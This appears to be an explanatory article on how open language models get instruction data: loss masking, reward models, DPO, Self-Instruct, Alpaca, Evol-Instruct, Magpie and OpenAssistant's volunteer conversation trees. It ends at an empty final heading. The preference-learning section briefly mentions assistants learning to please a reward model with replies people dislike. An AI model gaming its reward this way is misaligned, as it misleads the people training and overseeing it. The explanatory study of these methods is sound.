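# Self-generated instructions and crowd-sourced human conversations as training data for open language models

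## What is instruction data, and why was it scarce?

Instruction data is a collection of example requests, each with a good reply, that developers use to turn a language model into an assistant. A language model first learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it has not been trained to answer people. Developers then train it further on prompts, which are what users write, and replies, which are what the assistant writes back. Researchers call this step instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). An "instruction" is a prompt that sets a task.

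In the early 2020s, a few companies owned the best instruction data, which they collected from their customers and from paid writers. Open projects, which publish their data, code and models for others to inspect and reuse, needed substitutes. In *SELF-INSTRUCT* (2022), Wang, Kordi and colleagues used a language model to expand a few human-written tasks into many thousands. For *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues asked volunteers to write whole conversations.

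### From continuing text to answering

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) compares how a base model and an assistant respond to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." The base model, GPT-3, continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. The assistant, InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further, replied that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 produces what would fit if the prompt were text on some random web page. On such a page, one exercise for six-year-olds may well follow another, so GPT-3's continuation was a reasonable prediction even though it was useless as an answer.

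Users can get a base model to answer by putting a few example exchanges before the prompt. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested how well this works in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind InstructGPT. Human raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with example exchanges in 71 per cent. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best examples, and the test used the best set they found. Format therefore explained part of the gap, but most of it remained when GPT-3 was given the examples.

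Instruction tuning keeps the training objective of the base model, which is to make the next token more probable, and changes what the model trains on. Developers put every conversation into a fixed layout, with special markers that open the user's turn and the assistant's turn and another that ends each reply. They then count the model's errors on the replies only. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, a comparison of open instruction datasets, give the loss in a form equivalent to this:

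$$L = -\sum_{j} m_j \,\log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

Here $t_j$ is the $j$-th token of the conversation, $t_{<j}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives that token. The mask $m_j$ is 1 if the token belongs to a reply and 0 if it belongs to a prompt. Suppose a reply has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The loss is then $-\ln(0.5 \times 0.25 \times 0.8) = -\ln 0.1$, or about 2.3, regardless of the probability the model gives the prompt. Training lowers the loss by making the human-approved reply more likely. In a conversation of several turns, developers can count every assistant turn toward the loss or only the last.

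Because the mask excludes the prompt from the loss, the model conditions on prompts but isn't trained to write them. The prompts determine which situations the training covers, and the model learns what to do in those situations from the replies. A project can therefore take prompts and replies from different sources, as many have.

Masking prompt tokens is a convention more than a proven optimum. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) trained 525 models, one for each combination of five base models, three datasets and 35 weightings of prompt and reply tokens. The standard setting, zero for prompts and one for replies, never had the best average score. The best setting beat it by 6.55 per cent on average, though the gain was under 3 per cent in more than half of the fifteen pairings of model and dataset. The comparison also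 favours the alternative, because the best of the 35 settings was picked after the results were in, while the standard setting was fixed beforehand. The results are a reason to tune the weights, but only weak evidence that masked training is badly wrong.

### Learning from comparisons

SFT needs someone to write a good reply. Preference data needs only a judgement of which of two or more replies to the same prompt is better, and people usually find that easier. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine replies per prompt, which yields between six and 36 pairs. From such pairs developers train a reward model: a language model altered to output a single score $r$ for a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$. Its loss for a pair is

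$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $y_c$ is the reply that the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected. The term inside the logarithm is the predicted probability that the rater prefers $y_c$: one half when the scores are equal, about 0.88 when the chosen reply leads by two points. Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to use. The assistant writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the assistant towards whatever scored well. Because the reward model is only a stand-in for human raters, an assistant can learn to please it with replies that people would dislike. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty that grows as the assistant drifts from its SFT version.

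*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The method uses the same pairs and the same form of loss, but the score of a reply becomes $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which measures how much more probable the reply is under the model being trained than under a frozen earlier copy. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. Each step widens the gap in score between chosen and rejected replies. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, judges that reinforcement learning still does slightly better in controlled comparisons, but that the direct method is far easier and cheaper to run. The method removed a technical obstacle for open projects, but they still needed the pairs of chosen and rejected replies.

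These procedures also define "alignment" in most of this literature. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that theirs fits a model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", chiefly OpenAI's contractors and researchers. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and when labeling training data they were told to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. The resulting model followed instructions even when it should not have. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 of the same size. Following instructions and matching stated preferences is a narrower achievement than making a system's aims safe. "Open alignment" uses "alignment" in this narrow sense, to mean turning base models into helpful and reasonably harmless assistants in public view.

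### Scoring an assistant

Researchers score assistants in three main ways. Benchmarks are sets of questions with known answers, such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They are cheap and repeatable, but they don't cover most of what people ask for, such as a letter or a plan. For open-ended requests, human raters compare the replies of two systems, and a system's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. OpenAI's raters agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Since 2023, many projects have replaced the raters with an LLM judge, a language model that reads both replies and picks one. In AlpacaEval, a widely used test of this kind, GPT-4 compared a system's replies to 805 prompts with those of an older OpenAI model.

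LLM judges favour long replies. In the *Camels* comparison, Wang and colleagues found that a model's win rate under GPT-4 rose closely with the average number of distinct tokens in its replies. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter base model on different datasets. With Flan V2, a set of reworked academic tasks with short answers, the model scored 50.6 on MMLU and won 3.2 per cent of the judge's comparisons. With ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations shared by users, it scored 49.3 and won 70.5 per cent. The replies in ShareGPT are more than eleven times as long as those in Flan V2. Some of the gap in win rate is surely deserved, since a user who asks for advice wants more than a phrase. But a win rate alone cannot separate usefulness from length, so whether one kind of data appears better than another can depend on the kind of score used.

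### Who held the data in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI's own supply began with a circular problem. To train a model that follows instructions, the company needed instructions, and customers rarely sent them to GPT-3. Contractors therefore wrote the first prompts. Once an early InstructGPT was available in 2021, customers began typing real requests into its test page, under a notice that OpenAI might train on them. The sizes of the training sets show the handover:

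| Training stage | Prompts by contractors | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

About 40 contractors supplied the example replies and the rankings, and anyone with enough money could have hired as many. The customers' prompts were harder to get, because only a company with a working product received them, and each better model attracted more. Computing power was a smaller barrier. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3.

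Most public instruction data came from academic work. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had spent years building datasets for tasks such as classification, translation and question answering, and collections such as FLAN and T0 added written instructions to the examples. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each collection and compared the resulting models with their own SFT model, which was trained on about 13,000 prompts. Despite the much larger datasets, the T0 version won only 26.8 per cent of comparisons and the FLAN version 29.8 per cent. The test favoured OpenAI because the prompts came from its own customers, but the academic datasets did differ in content from what those customers asked for. Classification and question answering made up about 18 per cent of their requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up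 about 57 per cent.

By mid-2023 open instruction data was plentiful, but little of it was human conversation. Of the twelve datasets in the *Camels* comparison, three reworked NLP tasks, six were generated by OpenAI's models, and one, ShareGPT, paired human prompts with machine replies. Only Dolly and OpenAssistant consisted of material that people had written from scratch for the purpose, and together they held about 50,000 examples, against some 485,000 in the six generated sets. Kilcher and colleagues complained that human feedback data was expensive, often proprietary and held by a few laboratories. The counts support their complaint, although they had every reason to stress the shortage because they were introducing a corpus meant to address it.

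### Four separate shortages

"Human data" in these complaints covers four things, and a dataset can supply some of them without the others.

Prompts were scarce because they depend on having users. A hired writer can invent a request, but has to guess what people want and how they will phrase it. Replies were scarce because good ones take time and knowledge. The shortage of replies has eased the most. In the November 2026 version of the book, Lambert takes the view that stronger models now write better replies than most people can at scale, except on the hardest problems.

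Judging replies is easier than writing them, but the judgements go out of date. Preference training works best on comparisons between replies from the model being trained or closely related models, so a new model needs new comparisons. According to Lambert, a small contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000, with the data delivered over about six weeks. He also writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected the data. That claim leaves out OpenAssistant, whose volunteers' rankings have been public since 2023.

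Finally, the right to use and inspect the data was scarce. According to Lambert, vendors' default contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data they paid for. The makers of Vicuna, a well-known open assistant from 2023, trained it on publicly shared ShareGPT conversations but never released their exact dataset. Wang and colleagues therefore had to use someone else's reconstruction, and outsiders could not check which conversations the model was trained on.

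## How does a model write its own instruction data?

When a user asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a child, it wrote more requests of the same kind instead of answering. This tendency makes a base model a poor assistant but useful for generating a long list of requests. Wang and colleagues used it in their method, Self-Instruct. They showed GPT-3 a few tasks, let it continue the list, prompted it to answer the new tasks, filtered the results and trained GPT-3 on what was left. From 175 human-written tasks they obtained 52,445 instructions, for about $600 in OpenAI fees. Later methods kept much of this procedure but changed parts of it, especially which model writes the data.

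### The Self-Instruct pipeline

The researchers and their laboratory colleagues wrote the 175 seed tasks without consulting existing datasets. Each seed has an instruction and one worked example, called an instance, which contains a correct output and, if the task needs one, an input. For the instruction "Sort the given list ascendingly", the input is a list of numbers and the output is the same list in order. "Write an essay about school safety" needs no input. Twenty-five of the seeds are classification tasks, whose answers come from a small set of labels.

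To get new instructions, a script draws eight from the pool, six written by humans and two generated earlier by GPT-3. It prints them as a numbered list under the heading "Come up with a series of tasks" and adds an empty ninth entry. GPT-3 fills in that entry and continues the list until it stops on its own or reaches the sixteenth. The two generated examples are included for variety, while the other six always come from the human-written seeds, so the seeds influence generation throughout the run.

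GPT-3 then identifies whether each new instruction is a classification task, using a prompt that contains 31 seed instructions with the correct answers, 12 of them classification tasks. The result determines whether GPT-3 writes the input or the output first. For most tasks, it writes the input first, prompted with complete examples from other tasks. This order produced unbalanced data for classification tasks. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 usually wrote a correct sentence, so most examples would have had the same label. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-3 list the possible labels for classification tasks first and then write an input for each one.

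Simple rules discard bad material, but none of them checks whether an answer is right. A new instruction enters the pool only if its wording differs enough from every instruction already there. The script also drops instructions that mention images, pictures or graphs, because a text model usually cannot handle them. It removes duplicate instances, instances that give different outputs for the same input, and outputs that repeat the input.

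Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 only after the pool was complete, with the instruction and input as the prompt and the output as the reply. They varied the layout, sometimes putting "Task:" before the instruction, so that the model would not depend on one format. The training cost another $338.

### How the filter measures similarity

The filter compares wordings with ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap between two texts. It uses their longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If $A$ and $B$ are the texts and $|A|$ and $|B|$ are their lengths in words, then

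$$\text{ROUGE-L}(A,B) = \frac{2 \cdot \text{LCS}(A,B)}{|A| + |B|}$$

Self-Instruct rejects a new instruction if its similarity score with any instruction in the pool is 0.7 or more. The score is 0 for texts with no words in common and 1 for identical texts.

Suppose the pool contains "Write a short story about a dog" and GPT-3 proposes "Write a short poem about a cat". Each has seven words, and five of them ("write a short" and "about a") match in order, so the score is 5/7, about 0.71. The filter rejects the proposal, although writing a poem is a different task from writing a story. If the proposal were instead "Compose a brief tale concerning a hound", it would share only the two occurrences of "a" with the instruction in the pool. It would score 2/7, about 0.29, and pass, although the task is the same.

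Accepting a reworded repeat does more harm than rejecting a new task, which wastes only the small amount of compute used to generate it. The repeat enters the training set, so the number of instructions overstates the number of different tasks. Under the threshold, a new instruction of 16 words, about the average for GPT-3's instructions, must differ in at least five words from any existing instruction of the same length, even where changing one noun would make it a new task. Several later projects instead compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

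### What GPT-3 wrote and what it learned

The 52,445 instructions that survived the filter came with 82,439 instances, whose outputs were short, averaging 19 words. GPT-3 was much better at inventing tasks than at solving them. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 instructions, with one instance each, and found that 92 per cent described a valid task and 79 per cent had a suitable input, but only 58 per cent had a correct output. The share that passed all three checks was 54 per cent.

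Training on this material still helped. Wang and colleagues first tested the model on 119 unseen tasks from Super-Natural Instructions, a large collection of NLP tasks with written instructions. They again used ROUGE-L, now to score each reply against a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Untuned GPT-3 scored 6.8 and the self-trained version scored 39.9. InstructGPT-001, an early version that OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8.

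Much of that jump may come from learning to answer briefly and stop. Untuned GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop, and ROUGE-L penalises extra words. If the reference answer is a single word, a reply that gives it and then adds 28 more words scores 2/30, or 6.7 on this scale. A model that learned only to be brief would score far higher without being able to solve any more tasks.

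Human ratings are better evidence of usefulness. Some of the researchers wrote 252 new instructions like those users might send, on topics such as e-mail, social media and programming. Two of them rated the replies on a four-level scale without knowing which model had written each. If replies with minor flaws count as acceptable, the self-trained GPT-3 gave acceptable replies 5 percentage points less often than InstructGPT-001. GPT-3 models trained on two collections of academic tasks did much worse, and OpenAI's two later versions of InstructGPT did better. The same group wrote both the seeds and the test, which may have helped the model a little. On average, a seed's closest match among the 252 test instructions had a ROUGE-L similarity score of 0.34, compared with 0.21 among the academic ones.

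On the user-style test, performance rose with the number of generated instructions but almost levelled off after 16,000, so the remaining two-thirds of the data added little. Improving the answers helped more. Wang and colleagues had text-davinci-003, the strongest InstructGPT model of the time, rewrite every output, which meant the training data no longer came only from GPT-3. GPT-3 trained on the new versions did 10 per cent better than GPT-3 trained on its own outputs.

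### A tuned model as the writer

*Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) developed a similar method at the same time, using only 15 seeds arranged in five sets of three. Each prompt showed the model one set and had it write a fourth example. The model first wrote the instruction and input, sampling freely among likely continuations to encourage variety. It then wrote the output in a separate step, always choosing the most probable next token to favour accuracy. When the model wrote everything in one step instead, a student model trained on the data scored 45.2 rather than 46.9. The main run produced 68,478 examples, and rewording the instructions brought the total to 240,670. Of 200 examples sampled from the first batch, 56.5 per cent were correct, close to the figure for Self-Instruct.

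The writer was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions. Honovich and colleagues also tried untuned GPT-3, to find out which step depended on the tuning. In each condition they trained the same 11-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples and tested it on Super-Natural Instructions:

| Writer of instructions and inputs | Writer of outputs | Student's score |
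|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | 48.7 |
| Untuned GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 | 44.2 |
| Untuned GPT-3 | Untuned GPT-3 | 4.1 |

A base model could write usable prompts, but its replies were not usable. They often began with the right answer and then drifted into repetition. Self-Instruct did get usable replies from untuned GPT-3, probably because its requests included finished examples and its script cut the text off where the next task began. Honovich and colleagues gave GPT-3 only the task, without examples, when they had it write replies.

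Unnatural Instructions estimates that a person could write its 15 seed examples in about an hour, but those few examples have a large influence. Four of the five seed sets led to scores between 46.0 and 46.9, while the fifth led to 41.9. In that weaker set, only one example in three stated which answers were allowed, and more than two-thirds of the tasks the model generated from it lacked such a statement. The seeds came from Super-Natural Instructions, a collection that many people had helped to write.

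In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) prompted the stronger text-davinci-003 with the 175 Self-Instruct seeds. They then used the 52,000 examples it generated to train a different model, Meta's seven-billion-parameter base model LLaMA 7B. Generating the examples cost less than $500, and the training run cost less than $100. In a blind comparison on the Self-Instruct test, five of the researchers preferred Alpaca's reply 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

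This near tie made Alpaca famous, but 179 comparisons are too few to rule out a difference of several percentage points in either direction. A tie on such prompts also doesn't mean that Alpaca matched text-davinci-003's knowledge. Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca hallucinated often, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974. Alpaca did clearly pick up text-davinci-003's style, including its short answers.

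Alpaca's makers also put more human guidance into the request itself, by adding a list of rules before the eight examples. *REFINE-AF* (2025), a later extension of Self-Instruct by Roy, Ray and colleagues, reprints the request. The model should vary its verbs, mix questions with commands, cover several kinds of task, ask for nothing that a language model cannot do, and write each instruction in one or two English sentences. Each rule is a person's decision about what the data should look like, and it affects all 52,000 examples.

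### Harder and more varied prompts

Neither Self-Instruct nor Alpaca controls how difficult the new tasks are. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, in which a model rewrites existing instructions to make them harder. A script picks one of six rewriting prompts at random, and ChatGPT applies it to an instruction. Five of the prompts raise the difficulty by adding a constraint, increasing depth, using more specific terms, requiring more reasoning steps, or including a complicated input such as a block of structured data. The sixth is for creating a new and rarer instruction from the same field. Most rewrites are limited to 10 to 20 added words, so difficulty rises gradually. ChatGPT then answers the new instruction, and the cycle repeats. Four rounds turned Alpaca's 52,000 instructions into 250,000.

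A rewrite counts as a failure in four cases:

- ChatGPT judges that it asks for nothing new.
- The reply contains "sorry" and is shorter than 80 words.
- The reply consists only of punctuation and very common words.
- The new instruction copies phrases from the rewriting prompt.

When an attempt fails, the old instruction goes back into the pool to be tried again. The rule about "sorry" is a simple way to catch impossible tasks, but it also removes short refusals and admissions of ignorance, so a student model trains on few examples of either.

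Ten hired annotators compared the resulting model with its teacher, ChatGPT, on 218 prompts that the *WizardLM* team had gathered from online projects and forums. The model won 28.0 per cent of the comparisons and ChatGPT won 40.8 per cent. On the hardest prompts, however, the model won 42.9 per cent and ChatGPT 35.0 per cent. This suggests the rewriting worked as intended, although the hardest prompts were only part of a small test. The human-written starting material was still the 175 Self-Instruct seeds, now two steps removed from the final data, plus six carefully worded rewriting prompts.

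Evol-Instruct needs an existing dataset, whereas Chen, Qadri and colleagues (2024), in *GenQA*, tried to get variety from the wording of the request alone. As an illustration, they asked Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro a thousand times to name a random colour and got 33 different answers. They then told the model to list 100 colours and print the one at a given position, chosen afresh each time, and got 383. Adding a second list, with 100 variants of the chosen colour, raised the count to 782. The model has to write down unlikely options before it picks one, and the random position keeps it from always picking the most likely one.

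Most of GenQA's 11 million questions came from such "generator prompts", with topics and subtopics in place of colours. People wrote no example questions, but they put a good deal of work into wording the prompts. Gemini took requests literally, so a request for a question about cultural anthropology tended to yield one about the discipline's founder. Chen and colleagues therefore asked for a question that only an expert in the subtopic could answer, but that was not about the subtopic itself. They also found that ending a prompt with a phrase such as "Be weird" or "Don't ask the first thing you think of" made the questions more varied.

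### Prompts from an empty turn

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, used no seed examples and, for their main datasets, no prompt asking the model to write instructions. They gave Llama-3-Instruct, Meta's tuned model, only the start of its usual conversation layout, up to and including the marker that opens the user's turn. The most likely text after that marker is a user's request, so the model wrote one. A script then put the request back into the layout, added the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and collected the reply. The versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters together wrote four million such pairs, at an estimated 12 cents and $1.10 per thousand respectively.

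For comparison, Xu and colleagues also ran Self-Instruct, using the 8-billion-parameter model to write the examples. They trained the Llama 3 8B base model on each dataset and measured its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for reply length. The trained model won 7.2 per cent of comparisons with 100,000 Self-Instruct examples and 22.0 per cent with 300,000 Magpie examples. Magpie's larger dataset gives it an advantage, but size alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since the same base model won only 9.1 per cent after training on more than six million GenQA conversations.

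Mathematics was Magpie's weak point. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, models trained on its filtered data solved 48 to 52 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for Meta's tuned model. Without steering, Llama-3-Instruct rarely wrote requests that required reasoning. Xu and colleagues steered it with a description of the chatbot's speciality and added 150,000 examples in mathematics, code and reasoning, which raised the score to 63 per cent.

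Magpie got good prompts from an empty turn even with models tuned using the usual loss mask, which gives a model no practice in writing prompts. Xu and colleagues suspected that such models memorise some of the prompts anyway. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on OLMo 2, an open model whose developers publish its tuning data. They generated a million texts from the opening markers alone and searched the 939,000 examples used for SFT for the closest match to each.

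Many of the generated texts were near copies of training examples. One arithmetic problem had the same numbers, the same answer and almost the same working as a training example, and differed mainly in the incorrect answer options. The pair's similarity was 0.99 when measured by comparing embeddings, but only 0.70 by a measure based on character edits, well below the 0.9 that researchers commonly require to call a text memorised. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching undercounts such copies at least tenfold. Like Self-Instruct's filter, it misses texts that have the same content in different words.

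Magpie's seeds therefore come, at least in part, from the teacher model's own training. Meta tuned Llama-3-Instruct on more than ten million examples and has not published them, so outsiders cannot repeat the OLMo test on that model or find out how many of Magpie's prompts are copies of those examples.

*CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (2025) avoids both seeds and an outside teacher by starting from a large body of ordinary text. The method sorts passages by whether they could serve as questions or answers, then builds training pairs from them. The human contribution is the text itself, as in instruction backtranslation, where a model writes a prompt to fit an existing passage.

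### Changing how the writer is trained or decoded

Most of the methods above rely on large commercial models or on models that a company has already tuned. Roy and colleagues went back to base models, with three small open ones: Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B. They kept the 175 seeds, the six-to-two mix of examples and the ROUGE-L filter. Before a model wrote its instances, however, they trained it with reinforcement learning to write better ones. The reward for a prompt $x$ and the text $y$ that the model writes for it is

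$$r(x,y) = 0.0078\,\text{Rew} - 0.4421\,\text{Und} + 0.3212\,\text{Nat} + 0.1520\,\text{Coh} - 0.0274$$

Here Rew is the score from a reward model that the OpenAssistant project released, while Und, Nat and Coh are automatic ratings of how understandable, natural and coherent the text is. The formula subtracts Und, which looks odd for a rating of understandability. Roy and colleagues took the formula from earlier work and read Und as a measure of complexity, so simpler text scores higher. No person rates anything during the run, but human preferences still influence it through the OpenAssistant score.

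The gains were small. Each model trained on 15,000 instructions of its own making, and the table compares the result with plain Self-Instruct on the 119 tasks from Super-Natural Instructions:

| Model | Self-Instruct | REFINE-AF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.04 | 6.16 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.44 | 6.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.00 | 6.13 |

Roy and colleagues point out that 64 to 66 per cent of the tasks improved, and they also rated the new method's replies to the 252 user-style instructions more highly. But on the same 119 tasks, untuned GPT-3 had scored 6.8 and GPT-3 trained on its own data had scored 39.9. Either the small models had not learned to give a short answer and stop, or the two teams ran the test differently. The generated data was not an obvious cause, since an expert judged 58 to 65 per cent of the sampled outputs correct, at least as many as in GPT-3's data. With scores this low,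 the experiment provides little evidence about whether a small base model can teach itself. Generating the data was also slow, with 15,000 instructions taking about 20 days on a single graphics processor.

Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, changed the way a tuned teacher picks its words. An ordinary reply mixes what the teacher learned from its original training with what it learned from tuning. Ichinose and colleagues point to earlier evidence that students absorb little of a teacher's knowledge through SFT, and they treat that part of the reply as noise. To suppress it, they run the tuned model alongside its own base version. At each position $i$ in the reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, a candidate token $v$ gets the score

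$$s(v) = \log P_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<i}) - \log P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

The score is high when tuning made the token more likely. Direct preference optimization uses the same kind of ratio to score whole replies. Choosing tokens by this score alone would favour odd tokens that have very low probability under both models. A candidate's probability under the tuned model must therefore be at least $\alpha$ times that of the model's most likely token.

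Suppose the tuned model gives "In" a probability of 0.40, "Sure" 0.30 and a stray symbol 0.001, while the base model gives them 0.40, 0.02 and 0.00001. Their scores are 0, about 2.7 and about 4.6. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a candidate needs a probability of at least 0.04 under the tuned model. That rules out the stray symbol, so the method picks "Sure".

Ichinose and colleagues tried three teachers with three students each. In all nine pairings, students trained on contrastive replies beat students trained on the same teacher's ordinary replies in AlpacaEval 2 win rates and on WildBench, a test built from real conversations. The advantage held in eight pairings after a correction for length, but in only five on MT-Bench, which has just 80 conversations. A separate LLM judge rated the two sets of replies about equally good, which fits the idea that the students benefited from what the replies emphasised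 rather than from higher quality. Although the replies are machine-made, all 250,333 prompts came from people and were taken from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of conversations between users and chatbots.

Bootstrapping from seeds has also spread beyond question answering. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) applies it to long tasks at a computer's command line. It started with 639 verified tasks from a dataset built from records of real use. The first round produced 2,820 tasks that passed validation, and each later round, up to the fifteenth, grew from a selection of earlier tasks. In Self-Instruct, people had written three-quarters of the examples in every request. The newer method instead relies on validation and on a cap that limits how much of the selection any one kind of task can fill.

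### Self-generation and distillation

In self-generation, a model trains on text it wrote itself, whereas in distillation a student trains on text from a different, usually stronger, model. Wang and colleagues note that Self-Instruct can count as distillation in a loose sense, with the same model as teacher and student. GPT-3 could not learn new facts from its own answers. Its gains had to come from the seeds, the filtering, and training it to do by default what it could already do when a prompt contained examples. In distillation, a tuned teacher can also pass on behaviour that its developers paid people to demonstrate or judge.

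The names of methods are a poor guide to which kind they are. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, count a process as self-improvement if it repeats without continuous human supervision, even when it uses teacher models or outside judges. *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (2025), a survey of instruction tuning, puts bootstrapping in a class of its own, with variable quality but high scalability "without reliance on external models or humans". Hardly any of the methods here fit that description:

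| Method | Writer | Model it trains | Human work at the start | Human work inside the writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3, untuned | GPT-3 | 175 tasks | Only the text it first trained on |
| Unnatural Instructions | text-davinci-002 | T5 | 15 examples | OpenAI's tuning data |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | LLaMA | 175 tasks and a list of rules | OpenAI's tuning data |
| Evol-Instruct | ChatGPT | LLaMA | Alpaca's data and six rewriting prompts | OpenAI's tuning data |
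| GenQA | Mainly Gemini 1.0 Pro | Llama 3 | A handful of prompts | Google's tuning data |
| Magpie | Llama-3-Instruct | Llama 3 and others | None for the main datasets | Meta's tuning data |
| REFINE-AF | Llama 2, Mistral | The same models | 175 tasks and a list of rules | Preferences, through the reward model |
| Contrastive decoding | Qwen3, Gemma 3 | Llama 3.1, Qwen3, Gemma 3 | 250,333 user prompts | The teachers' tuning data |

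Only Self-Instruct and REFINE-AF are self-generation in the strict sense, and REFINE-AF also uses an outside reward model. Magpie is a borderline case. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-Instruct writes data for the Llama 3 base model of the same size, the two models share their pretraining, but Meta has also tuned the Instruct model. After training on 300,000 examples, a small fraction of what Meta had used, the base model matched the Instruct model on AlpacaEval 2.

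Barbero and colleagues conclude more broadly from their copies that distilling a model partly means training indirectly on its original dataset. They could show this only for open models. If this also holds for closed models, Alpaca learned indirectly from the contractors' replies and customers' prompts that open projects could not obtain directly. Its data cost less than $500 partly because OpenAI had already paid for that work.

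## How did volunteers build an open conversation corpus?

OpenAssistant tried to collect from unpaid volunteers the kind of written and ranked replies that OpenAI paid contractors to produce. From January 2023, volunteers used a website to write prompts, answer each other's prompts in the role of the assistant, and judge the results. More than 13,500 volunteers contributed to the first release, in April 2023, which contained 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings.

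OpenAssistant is a crowd-sourced corpus, meaning people wrote both the prompts and the replies for a shared dataset. A logged corpus such as WildChat records real users talking to a chatbot, so people wrote only the prompts.

### Many conversations from one prompt

The project stored its conversations as trees, which different volunteers extended at different times instead of chatting with one another. Each tree starts from an initial prompt, called the root. The root has one or more assistant replies, and each reply can have follow-ups from a "prompter", the project's name for whoever plays the user. The two roles alternate down the tree. A path from the root to any message below it is called a thread and reads as an ordinary conversation.

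OpenAssistant's description of its second release, *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, shows part of a real tree whose root is the question "Why can't we divide by 0?" Two assistant replies each give their own explanation. Under the second, a prompter remarks that "Math is confusing" and brings up irrational numbers, and another assistant reply explains what those are. The question, the second reply, the remark and the last explanation form one thread.

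The first reply to the question belongs to a separate thread. Volunteers also ranked it against the second reply, because they ranked different replies to the same message. A developer can use the threads in a tree as examples for supervised fine-tuning and the ranked replies as preference data.

Branching also reduces how much volunteers have to write. Under the settings that Kilcher and colleagues list, a prompter's message gets up to two assistant replies, an assistant reply gets one follow-up, and a tree should reach nine messages. A tree that follows this pattern exactly has one root, two replies, two follow-ups and four final replies. These form four threads of four messages each, which would take 16 messages if people wrote them separately. The tree also contains three pairs of competing replies. However, the threads share much of their text, so they are less varied than four separate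 conversations.

### One message at a time

Volunteers come and go, and a half-written conversation is of little use. The website therefore split the work into single steps, so that someone who stayed for five minutes could still finish something. Visitors chose a type of task or received a random one, weighted towards what the project needed at that moment. There were five main types:

- Write a prompt that could start a new conversation.
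- Reply as the assistant to the conversation so far.
- Reply as the prompter, for example with a follow-up question, a clarification or a change of direction.
- Label someone else's message, by marking spam and breaches of the guidelines and by rating qualities such as creativity and politeness on a five-point scale.
- Rank two or more assistant replies to the same message.

Replying as the assistant took the most effort, since volunteers often had to look things up. Many still called it the most enjoyable task because the topics were varied.

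Volunteers had written guidelines for each role. Assistants were to be polite and concise, present only information they had verified, warn users about risky subjects such as medicine and law, and give at least two common viewpoints when asked for an opinion. People who ranked replies were to place an admission of ignorance below a correct answer but above a wrong one. Although replies were supposed to be concise, a progress bar under the reply box encouraged volunteers to write longer messages.

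The guidelines told prompters to ask about real-life situations and to vary their phrasing and politeness. Prompters were also told to avoid typing errors, attempts to override the assistant's purpose, and requests that the assistant could only refuse. These rules made the corpus cleaner, but they also removed some of what happens in real use, where people misspell words and test a chatbot's limits.

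### From first prompt to finished tree

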